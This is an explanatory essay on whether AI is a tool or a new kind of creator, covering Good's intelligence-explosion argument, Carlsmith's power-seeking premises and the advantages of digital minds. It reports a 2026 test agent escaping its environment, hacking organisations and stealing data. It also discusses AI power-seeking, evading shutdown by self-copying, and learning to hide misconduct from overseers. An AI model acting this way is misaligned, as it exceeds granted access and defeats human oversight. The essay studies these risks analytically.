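# AI as a Tool and AI as a New Kind of Creator

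## Tools, agents and creators: the terms and the question

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people need thought to do, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Ordinary programs follow written instructions, but most modern AI systems learn from data. The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) how a training procedure adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system scores well at a task, though nobody has told it how to do the task. People mostly use these systems as they use a search engine, deciding what they want, asking for it and taking what comes back. Many analysts think this relationship would end if an AI could invent, plan and build better than people do. Others think it would continue, or don't expect such an AI.

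At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI is "not just another tool" but an agent. A person with a knife decides whether to cut salad or commit murder, he said, but AI is a knife that makes the decision itself. According to Digital Watch's session report, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari also said AI can create new forms of music, medicine and money. These claims are separate, because something can act without direction and create nothing, or come up with a new medicine while a chemist directs every step. Much of the dispute over whether AI is "just a tool" comes from people using the word "tool" to answer different questions.

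### The terms

A **tool** is something that extends what a person can do while the person chooses the goal, directs the use and judges the result. It can be as powerful or complicated as you like. A telescope is a tool, and so is a program that predicts the shapes of millions of proteins, as long as a person decides which proteins matter and what to do with the predictions.

Some writers use "tool" more loosely. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the legal scholar Frank Fagan (2026) defines an "autonomous tool" as a device of human origin that does a useful task without oversight. A wild honeybee doesn't qualify, but only because no human made it. Fagan imagines newsletter software that gathers articles, mails them to subscribers and collects the payments indefinitely with no manager, and still counts it as a tool. Under the stricter definition, the software stops being a tool once nobody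 directs it or checks what it sends out.

An **assistant** is an AI system that answers requests or carries out tasks that a person sets and reviews. An **agent** plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Fagan illustrates the difference with a request for help with a birthday party. The chatbot ChatGPT gives a list of things to consider. An AutoGPT, an early kind of agent that runs on a language model, comes up with a theme and a guest list and shops for the gifts.

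Computer scientists have never agreed on how much a system must do to count as an agent. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel compare seven definitions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The broadest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat. A much stricter 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Some philosophers also require an agent to act from beliefs and desires. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drop this requirement because, they argue, a robot can cross a room and do complicated things there without having beliefs like a person's. Companies that sell "AI agents" also use the term without this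 requirement, so a critic who replies that software has no intentions is using a different definition.

A **creator** is a system that produces new knowledge, designs or machines without a person supplying the decisive ideas. An idea is decisive if it is the insight that makes the solution work. An AI can be a creator even if somebody else posed the problem, and even if it draws on other people's work and methods, as human inventors do. In a long collaboration, it may be hard to determine whether a person supplied the decisive ideas.

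**Artificial general intelligence** (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, and its meaning has kept changing. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Taken literally, that includes manual work. In *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*, Jeremy Baum and John Villasenor (2023) point out that most of the ten most common American jobs, which included cashier, janitor and bartender, require it. Other definitions do not require physical abilities. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, reports the view of Morris and colleagues that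 a general system needs cognitive abilities, such as arithmetic, and metacognitive ones, such as knowing when to ask a person for clarification, while physical abilities only add to its generality.

The definitions also differ on autonomy, and this difference matters more for the question of tools. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. So does Aguirre, who defines AGI as high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. The psychologist Gary Marcus, whose definition Baum and Villasenor also quote, requires only intelligence that is flexible, general, resourceful and reliable at a human level or beyond. An AGI that people direct at every step is therefore possible under Marcus's definition but close to a contradiction under the charter's.

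**Superintelligence** is AI that greatly exceeds the best people, or whole organisations of people, in nearly all intellectual work. The difference between superintelligence and AGI is smaller than it looks, because Aguirre's "full" AGI already performs essentially all cognitive tasks at the level of top experts or above. No human being can do this; it would take the combined abilities of a large collection of top experts.

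### One mathematician, three arrangements

Suppose a mathematician who works on prime numbers uses the same AI model in different ways.

| | The model answers her question | The model works for days on her problem | The model picks the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem? | She does | She does | The AI |
| Who plans the work? | She does | Mostly the AI | The AI |
| Who has the decisive idea? | Usually she does | Either of them | The AI |
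| Who judges the result? | She does | She does | The AI first, then anyone who looks |

In the first arrangement, she is writing a paper and needs to know whether an inequality holds. She asks the model, which returns half a page of proof, and she checks it and carries on. The model may have saved her a week of work, but the paper is still hers. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, spent a day in 2026 using a model for routine work that would once have taken weeks. He felt like a conductor who no longer had to be the whole orchestra as well.

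Next she gives the model a problem she couldn't solve, along with her notes on what she tried. Software around the model lets it run programs and keep records, and she leaves it alone for several days. It tries an approach, finds the flaw, tries another and produces a proof. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to research with AI, calls a system in this role a research associate, meaning that the researcher brings the question and a plan, and the agent runs the loop of trying, testing and recording. She no longer controls the intermediate steps, but she still has to steer when the agent spends too long on a dead end, verify the proof, check that it is original and decide whether it deserves publication.

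The model is no cleverer than it was when it answered her question about the inequality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can be a very different sort of agent depending on the tools and surroundings that people give it. "Assistant" and "agent" therefore describe how a model is being used. Whether the AI was also a creator depends on her notes. It was not if they held the key idea and the agent only carried it through, but if she supplied only a question, the idea that solved it came from the AI.

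In the last arrangement, the model chooses its own problem. It surveys the field, picks a gap that seems important, states a conjecture and proves it. It also defines a new mathematical object and uses it to raise further questions or to write better software for finding proofs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Maissam Barkeshli, Michael Douglas and Michael Freedman, 2026) lists ten criteria for such an agent. Among other things, the agent must propose new theorems and definitions, select a few of its proposals as interesting, explain why, and keep making discoveries when it runs in a loop and adds each new result to its stored results.

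Selecting which results are worth reading is harder than it sounds, as Barkeshli and colleagues show with a deliberately trivial example. Joining k true statements in pairs with the word "and" gives about k² new true statements. Pairing those gives about k⁴, and after j rounds there are roughly k to the power 2^j, so ten statements become about 10³² in five rounds. All of them are provable, but none is worth reading. A machine that only produced correct theorems would overwhelm its users, so a mathematical creator that works alone needs something like taste to choose which theorems to present.

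In two recent scales of autonomy, systems at the highest level identify research problems themselves. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open AI model for mathematics and search, includes a scale for experiments. At its second-highest level, a system plans and runs a whole series of experiments, but people set the research objectives and resource limits. At the highest level, the system identifies the questions itself and uses its conclusions to decide what to study next. Ross King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reserves the top of a six-level scale for systems that can identify important problems and invent new concepts and methods without human intervention in the discovery process. If such a system builds a better AI, which then builds a better one again, the process is called **recursive self-improvement**.

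### Three questions inside one word

Calling something a tool gives a rough answer to three questions: how broad and strong its abilities are, how much it acts without direction, and whether the decisive ideas come from it.

A chess engine can beat every human player but, as Baum and Villasenor note, is no help in writing an essay on the causes of the First World War. A thermostat acts on its own but doesn't invent anything. Real AI systems also commonly rate high on one trait and lower on another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four systems on scales from 0 to 5. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy but only 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. Their other two scales grade how far a system can affect its surroundings and how complex its goals are, so none of the four scales measures whether an idea came from the system or from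 a person.

That omission matters because a system can invent without being broadly capable. In the 2000s, King's team built a robot scientist called Adam to study the genes of yeast. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran these with laboratory robots and used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis. By King's account, it was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycle of hypothesis and experiment. Adam was therefore a creator of a kind well before the first widely known chatbots, though it could work only in one highly structured area of biology. People who worry about AI as a creator, or look forward to it, have something much more general in mind.

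King also insists on reporting autonomy separately from capability and from the importance of the results. A system limited to a question its makers fixed in advance may still discover something important, and one with complete freedom may produce trivial or wrong work. People may also closely supervise a very capable system for safety or legal reasons, in which case its low autonomy does not reflect its abilities.

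Experts who seem to contradict each other are sometimes answering different questions. In February 2026 Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had yet to see a plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). That is a remark about where ideas come from. In July a new Fields medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" very shortly at what professional mathematicians currently do, as he said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. That is a remark about ability. Both could be right, if known methods in tireless and skilful combination were enough to outdo the professionals. (The evidence also moved a good deal between February and July.)

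Still, the three properties probably reinforce one another. People give more freedom to a system that has proved capable, and a system with more freedom has more chances to supply the key idea. Aguirre argues that humans are so effective because they combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that a machine with all three could replace people wholesale.

### Where AI stands, and four views of it

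In December 2026 AI systems work mainly in the first two of the mathematician's arrangements. They answer questions, write and debug software and search the scientific literature, and as agents they complete long tasks once somebody has set the goal. In mathematics, OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems and in October released 372 groups of results, nearly all of them from a single agent responding to a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The division of labour was different there, because Alpöge helped develop the strategy and guided the search, according to Techno-Science's *After Claude’s breakthrough, will mathematicians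 change careers?* People chose the problems in both cases, which is consistent with King's judgement in August that AI systems rarely decide for themselves which scientific problems are important.

Four views compete over what comes next:

- AGI would be a new kind of creator, because a machine that designs better than people could also design its own successors, as the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965.
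- AI is a normal technology, in the phrase of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: like electricity, it will spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions, and people can and should keep it under control.
- Present AI is neither an agent nor a creator, because it has no goals of its own and only reworks what people have already made.
- AGI would indeed be no tool, Aguirre among others holds, and for that reason people should decline to build it and develop **Tool AI**, powerful systems deliberately designed to inform or assist people and not to pursue goals by acting on their own.

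## The argument that a machine creator would differ in kind from earlier technology

The idea that thinking machines might one day stop being tools is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing argued that such machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments. The best-known explanation of how machines could get so far ahead appeared in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War.

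### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and the better machines could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and it would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". With one unstated premise filled in, the argument runs like this:

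1. Designing machines is intellectual work.
2. People can build a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual work.
3. That machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including better designers of machines.
4. Each generation's improvements are large enough, and come quickly enough, to keep the process going.
5. Machine intelligence therefore leaves human intelligence far behind, and people no longer need to invent anything.

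If somebody builds the machine, it will be a superior designer by definition. Whether anybody can build it is a separate question, and Good was much too optimistic about the date. He thought it "more probable than not" that it would be built within the twentieth century, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The missed date doesn't refute his argument, which is about what happens if the machine exists.

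The machine also has to be good at designing machines, which is different from getting better with practice. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* illustrates Good's idea with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times. It defeated earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. Its play improved, but its learning procedure stayed as its engineers wrote it, and it never became any better at designing Go programs.

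The weakest part of the argument is its unstated premise that the improvements keep coming. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some measure of design ability and its first redesign adds 20 points. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 20, 10, 5 and so on, and the score never reaches 140. If each adds 50% more than the one before, the gains are 20, 30, 45 and so on, and ten rounds add more than 2,200 points. If the first gain is g and each gain is r times the previous one, the total gain approaches g/(1 − r) when r is less than 1 and grows without limit otherwise. Good's definition specifies neither r nor the time each round takes, which could be an afternoon for a change to a program and years for a new chip factory. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, likewise points out that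 such feedback loops can peter out, and that anyone who assumes an explosion has to justify it.

Carlsmith uses "recursive self-improvement" for a single system that keeps upgrading itself, and "intelligence explosion" for any AI-driven loop that makes capabilities grow explosively. Most people who warn about the process today imagine a succession of models, which is closer to Good's wording. In a July 2026 interview for Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark described ChatGPT-7 creating ChatGPT-8, which would create ChatGPT-9. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

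A machine creator could differ in kind from earlier technology without an intelligence explosion, though. If the cycle of machines designing better machines stopped after two rounds, there would still be a machine that invents better than people do, and people would no longer be the main source of new machines.

Good wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that most writers leave out when they quote him. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, takes this to mean that Good didn't expect people to work out how to control the machine by themselves. Yet Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

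### What earlier machines left to people

People have always built things that outdo them. AISafety.info, an introductory site on the risks of AI, lists skyscrapers that are larger than we are, bulldozers that are stronger and aeroplanes that are faster, but none of these could invent a new machine.

Good had seen this division of labour at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, where staff had to find the daily settings of the German Enigma machine and couldn't keep up with thousands of messages a day by hand. Turing saw that it was easier to calculate what the settings were not, and he and his colleagues designed electrical machines that eliminated the impossible ones. The machines did far more of this work than any roomful of clerks could have, but the decisive idea was Turing's. In his paper, Good likewise describes machines at the time as faster and more accurate than man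 at routine calculation but inferior in imagination.

As long as that balance lasts, people whose work a machine takes over can move to work that it can't do. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the pocket calculator he had when he was ten was much better at multiplying than he would ever be. It didn't threaten his future as a physicist, because it could only multiply, and somebody still had to decide what to multiply and why. Earlier inventions led to new jobs, from locomotive engineer to programmer, because they created tasks that they couldn't perform themselves.

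An AGI, by definition, can do nearly all intellectual tasks, including most new ones. If its arrival created a new profession, an AGI could learn that profession too, perhaps before any person had finished training for it. This ability is the most important difference between an AGI and the steam engine, which took over one function and left everything else to people.

Machines able to do intellectual work wouldn't necessarily replace the people who do it, because cost matters too. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden objected that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. In a passage Barrat quotes, Good granted that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent. Good gave no basis for the figure. Carlsmith's preferred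 threshold for advanced AI is the point at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better *and more cheaply* than human workers. Until then, employers would have reason to hire people for intellectual work even if some expensive machine could do it better. Physical work, and work that customers want a person to do, might last longer.

### Kind or degree

The difference may be one of degree, which the word "kind" makes look like a sudden break. Inventing involves many jobs, such as choosing the goal, having the idea, designing the tests and judging the results, and machines can take these over one at a time. In the winter of 2025–26, Scientific American reported that AI systems had discovered more efficient sorting algorithms, while people still set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress. If machines took over those jobs too, no single step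 would have to mark the arrival of a new kind of thing. People also already live with entities more capable than any individual, such as large companies that can design an airliner, and don't usually call them a new species.

Carlsmith agrees that companies outdo individuals, especially at work that many people can do in parallel, but argues that human abilities still limit companies and human values still guide them in important ways. A company made up entirely of machines would lack both restraints.

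The more general reply is that a large enough difference in degree can change who decides. Suppose an engineer has to approve every design that an AI proposes. She can understand each design and reject it if there are ten a week, but if there are ten thousand, she can only read a few and sign the rest, or have another AI check them. Her job title and legal authority haven't changed, and the AI may be the same model running on more computers, but she no longer decides what the company builds. She could insist on approving only designs she has read, but then the company would have to give up most of them, and a competitor might not. So the shift depends on people's choices as well as on the machine, but it doesn't require a sudden jump in the machine's abilities.

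Biology gives some support to this reply. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but, as Carlsmith observes, have never controlled the fate of mice. He raises this as a weakness in the idea that greater intelligence brings control. But humans do have great power over the future of both animals, so the example may also show that control appears only when the difference in intelligence is large enough. Nobody knows how large that difference would have to be for machines to have similar power over people.

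### Species, aliens and agents

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo named and defended the **second species argument**, which relies on comparing humans with other animals. Human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which is how they came to control the world more than any other species. The argument is that AIs will eventually be more capable than people at the tasks this control depends on. If those AIs don't want to obey, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

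In 2024 Carlsmith opened his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* with a two-line version of the argument: AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. He likes it as a short explanation but calls it "very far from airtight logic", and his 2021 report gives some of the reasons. A single human without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human dominance may owe as much to culture and technology as to intelligence. People can also control much of the process that produces an AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing intentional to steer human evolution.

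Writers also compare AGI to aliens. Ngo borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that if a message from space announced that aliens would land sometime in the next century, we should prepare, even if we doubted the message and didn't know whether the aliens would be hostile. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, uses aliens to make the opposite point. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* (2026), he says that extinction by AI is about as worrying as the possibility that aliens might land tomorrow, and calls it a "made-up risk" known mainly from science fiction. Unlike Kaplan's example, Russell's includes a warning. AI companies' announcements that they are trying to build superintelligence are somewhat like that warning, although they don't show that the companies will succeed or that the result will be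 hostile.

Tegmark takes the comparison with species almost literally. In an October 2026 interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, he argued that people should think of superintelligent AI as a new species and not just as a tool, according to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026). He said a species is essentially something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself, and that AI can certainly copy itself. Robots that surpassed people physically and intellectually, he added, could clear land, build factories and produce more robots. He asked whether humans would still be in charge on Earth and, if not, why they should agree to that.

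This definition of a species is too broad to support the argument. A bacterium meets it and a computer virus nearly does, yet people don't ordinarily worry that either will govern them. Carlsmith mentions pathogens and computer viruses because they spread and resist removal but lack the intelligence and planning that would make an AI a rival. Copying would multiply the power of a machine that was already clever and had aims of its own, but calling a machine without those traits a "species" is mainly a vivid way of saying that it spreads.

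Harari's claim that AI is a knife that makes its own decisions is less about ability, since it would apply to a mediocre AI that acted without supervision. Good's argument would apply even if a brilliant machine sat idle until somebody asked it for a design, and people would then still choose what to build. Carlsmith notes that a system can produce an excellent business plan on request without being an agent in his sense, which requires choosing outputs because they promote some objective.

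Carlsmith also thinks "tool" and "competitor" both leave something out. An AI might turn out to be more like a fellow creature, such as a bear or an octopus, and he thinks "tool" would then be the wrong word even if the AI did everything people asked.

### From a difference in kind to a catastrophe

A new kind of creator could still be harmless. Even if Good's argument is correct, the machine would cause a catastrophe only if its goals diverged from ours, it could gain power, and people failed to correct it in time.

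Carlsmith's report breaks this down into six premises, all of which would have to be true by 2070. First, it becomes feasible to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy, and that make plans with a realistic understanding of what power would do for them. Second, there are strong incentives to build these systems. Third, systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look attractive to use. Fourth, some systems seek power in these ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, this power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

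In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises hold at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. He gave the feasibility premise alone about 65%, so his original figures imply roughly 8% for the other five together. Someone who is now certain that such machines are feasible, but accepts his other original figures, should therefore raise the estimate only from 5% to 8%, because most of the doubt concerns what goals the machines would have and how people would respond.

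Machines could have goals that diverge from ours without hating us. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on the subject, dismissed stories of resentful robots as science fiction and saw the danger in competition for scarce resources. In Tegmark's example in the InternetUA report, robots decide to cover California with data centres and want to demolish people's houses. When the residents resist, the robots treat them as an obstacle. People treat animals similarly, keeping horses because they are useful or likeable and destroying ants that get in the way.

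Ngo argues that a machine might develop goals of this sort because many training environments reward the pursuit of goals, these goals will sometimes grow larger in scope, and human desires are too complicated for existing methods to instil reliably. Of the steps in his argument, he is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and least confident that those AIs will pursue large-scale goals on their own. He also concedes that he may have relied too much on human analogies. Humans succeeded partly because of a relentless drive to survive and thrive, and it isn't clear that training would give an AI anything similar. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, a later paper of Ngo's, argues that undesirable goals are the likely default but acknowledges that evidence about AGIs is hard to get before anyone has built one.

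An incident reported in the summer of 2026 offers some evidence about weaker systems. OpenAI had given an experimental agent a task in a closed test environment. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the agent worked on it for four and a half days, broke out onto the internet and hacked into four other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face, where it stole data. He concluded that AI systems now have goals of their own. The incident supports a narrower claim, because OpenAI had supplied the task and the agent came up only with the means. That claim is still important, because it means an ordinary assignment was enough to lead the agent to take access nobody had granted it, even without an alien ambition.

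Carlsmith argues that a machine capable of planning well would often have a reason to seek power, such as money, computers or the ability to avoid being switched off, because power in this sense helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. He contrasts this with ordinary accidents such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to outwit the people containing it.

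A clever machine that wanted power might still fail to get it if its opponents were alert. They would have AI systems of their own, some of them built to detect bad behaviour in other systems. Tegmark replies that those who expect people to stay in charge never explain how people would control billions of machines smarter and faster than themselves. Carlsmith thinks people may hand the power over, and he imagines a laboratory that has bred chimpanzees more intelligent than humans. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment, although they would take control if that got them more of both. During a pandemic, the pressure to use them would be enormous. Politicians and companies that refused would lose to those that didn't, and each use would give the chimpanzees more influence outside the laboratory.

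Carlsmith thinks people might well still correct the problem. If a laboratory notices that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can shut the system down, though an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to remove. Weaker systems should also misbehave first, and more clumsily, which would warn people. But Carlsmith gives several reasons why warnings might not be enough. Training that punishes a model for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting which misconduct people would notice, so visible failures could become rarer while the underlying problem remained. And some developers would carry on despite the warnings, as the world has done with climate change more than a century after scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect.

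The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning of this sort, and the response was mixed. OpenAI disclosed it. Democracy Now! reported that more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI. President Trump said his administration was looking at controls, but that he didn't want restrictions that would put the country behind China.

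In 1998, Good wrote a short autobiography for an award, and Barrat later found it among Good's papers. In it, Good said he suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his famous article should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over. This prediction is more about governments than machines, and governments could still prove it wrong by agreeing on limits that none of them would accept alone.

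## The advantages a digital mind could have over a human one

Good's machine would overtake people because it would be a better designer. Other writers think that even a machine of ordinary human ability would have large advantages because it would be software. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Kaj Sotala (2012) calls any mind that runs on a computer a **digital mind**. This would include an AGI or an "upload", a hypothetical software copy of a particular person's mind. A digital mind needn't be conscious in this sense, since Sotala compares minds only by how well they can achieve their goals.

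In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far outdo people. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group guide to the book, a **speed superintelligence** does what a person can do, only faster. A **collective superintelligence** consists of many lesser minds that divide the work. A **quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. Bostrom thinks any of them could eventually lead to the others, for example if a very fast mind did the research needed to design one of higher quality. Most of the advantages he and Sotala list would make minds faster or more numerous, and it is less clear how much they would add to quality.

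### Speed

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Bostrom makes this comparison in a book passage that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Nerve fibres also carry signals at no more than 120 metres a second, whereas processors can communicate at the speed of light.

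A digital mind would not necessarily think ten million times faster. The brain makes up for its slow parts by using nearly 100 billion of them at once, and a computer needs an enormous number of steps to produce even a short piece of text. In October 2025, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated that the model GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion arithmetic operations per token, a piece of text that is on average somewhat shorter than a word.

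Comparing how fast people and models produce words gives a more sensible estimate of a digital mind's speed advantage. Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 30,000 tokens an hour. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, allows an AI worker 57.6 million tokens per 160-hour month, or 360,000 an hour, which is twelve times the human rate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that superintelligent AIs will run at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027.

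Much smaller differences in speed would matter too. Sotala calculates that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than a month on them every year.

A digital mind's speed helps only with the thinking part of a job. Suppose a biologist's project takes 100 days, with 60 spent reading, planning and analysing and 40 spent waiting for cells to grow. A mind that thinks 50 times faster would finish the first part in just over a day, but the cells would still need 40 days, so the whole project would go less than two and a half times faster. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* therefore forecasts that physical research will have advanced proportionally less than digital research by the end of the decade.

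Research on AI itself has a version of this problem, because researchers test ideas by training models, which takes time and a lot of computing power. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the output of AI laboratories. Digital researchers would run on the same chips as the experiments, but a laboratory could still gain from them if they had better ideas than its human staff or found mistakes before an expensive experiment began. Even so, researchers who think a thousand times faster wouldn't speed up the laboratory's research a thousandfold, because they would still have to wait for experiments. A fast mind would have a much greater advantage in pure mathematics, because proofs don't require experiments.

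### One trained system, many workers

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, attributes exact copying to the way engineers designed digital computers. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) explains that they accepted high energy use and precise manufacturing so that the same program would run identically on different machines. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. If a fire destroys the computer, a copy of the weights will work just as well on another one, so Hinton calls the model immortal.

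A brain learns in a way that suits its own neurons, and its knowledge dies with it. Hinton thinks engineers could build computers that similarly exploit the quirks of their own hardware and use very little power. But each machine's knowledge would be lost when its hardware failed, unless a newer machine had learned it by imitating the older one's outputs. Hinton compares this to education, which is slow and painful.

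Sotala points out that a person typically needs two or three decades before doing productive work, while a new copy of a digital mind needs only the hardware to run it. In the essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who interviews AI researchers, imagines what Google could do with a million copies of its best engineers, each with the original's skill and judgement. The company could also copy a small team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

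Present AI systems already have this advantage, within the limits of chip supply. Nobody knows exactly how many copies the available chips could run, partly because analysts don't agree on how much work counts as one worker. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. It divided this by the number that might correspond to a person's working day and got about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. 01.me estimated that there were 6.8 million worldwide in early 2026, based partly on what customers pay for AI services. The two estimates can't be measuring the same thing, because OpenAI owned only some of the world's chips.

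A later estimate counts agents running at the same time, without converting them into human workers. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported in October 2026 that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million agents based on leading models, or billions based on efficient open ones. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on Epoch AI's research from the Russian technology site iXBT, the total capacity to run agents on all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. That figure comes from a model of chip performance, and when Epoch AI checked it with a real AI system, one of Nvidia's newest chips delivered about half the predicted output.

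The other half of the trade-off Hinton describes is energy use. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. That is roughly 670 watts for the equivalent of one H100, a standard Nvidia chip, while a human brain runs on about 20, although one chip can serve many users at once. Computing is also expensive. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But Epoch AI also found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, so a copy that is too expensive for some job today may be affordable next year.

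Copying a digital mind multiplies only the abilities it already has. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, on real tasks from its office, and none met its standard for employees. A company that needed work of that standard couldn't get it simply by running a million copies of any of them.

### What 10,000 agents did in 88 hours

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours in September 2026, or about 880,000 agent-hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so a team of 440 people would need about a year to put in the same time.

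These figures measure how long the agents ran, not how much work an expert would have had to do. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens on this problem, or about 148,000 per agent-hour. At Epoch AI's rate of 30,000 tokens an hour for human thought, a person would need almost 2,200 working years to produce that many.

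But models often use many more words than a person would need to reach the same result. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour. At that rate, 130 billion tokens would equal only 65 to 650 working years. Even this range is uncertain, because the agents ran on a newer system and did mathematics instead of programming.

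There may also be no single exchange rate. Thousands of agents working in parallel may try the same bad idea, which an expert might reject in a minute. They also have to read one another's reports. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, about 270 each, so each sent one roughly every twenty minutes. The rate can also understate the agents' work, since 440 years of work by people who never had the right idea wouldn't have solved the problem.

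Cost is easier to compare. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing but gives no exact figure. Each million works out to about $1.14 per agent-hour, and most mathematicians earn more than that per hour.

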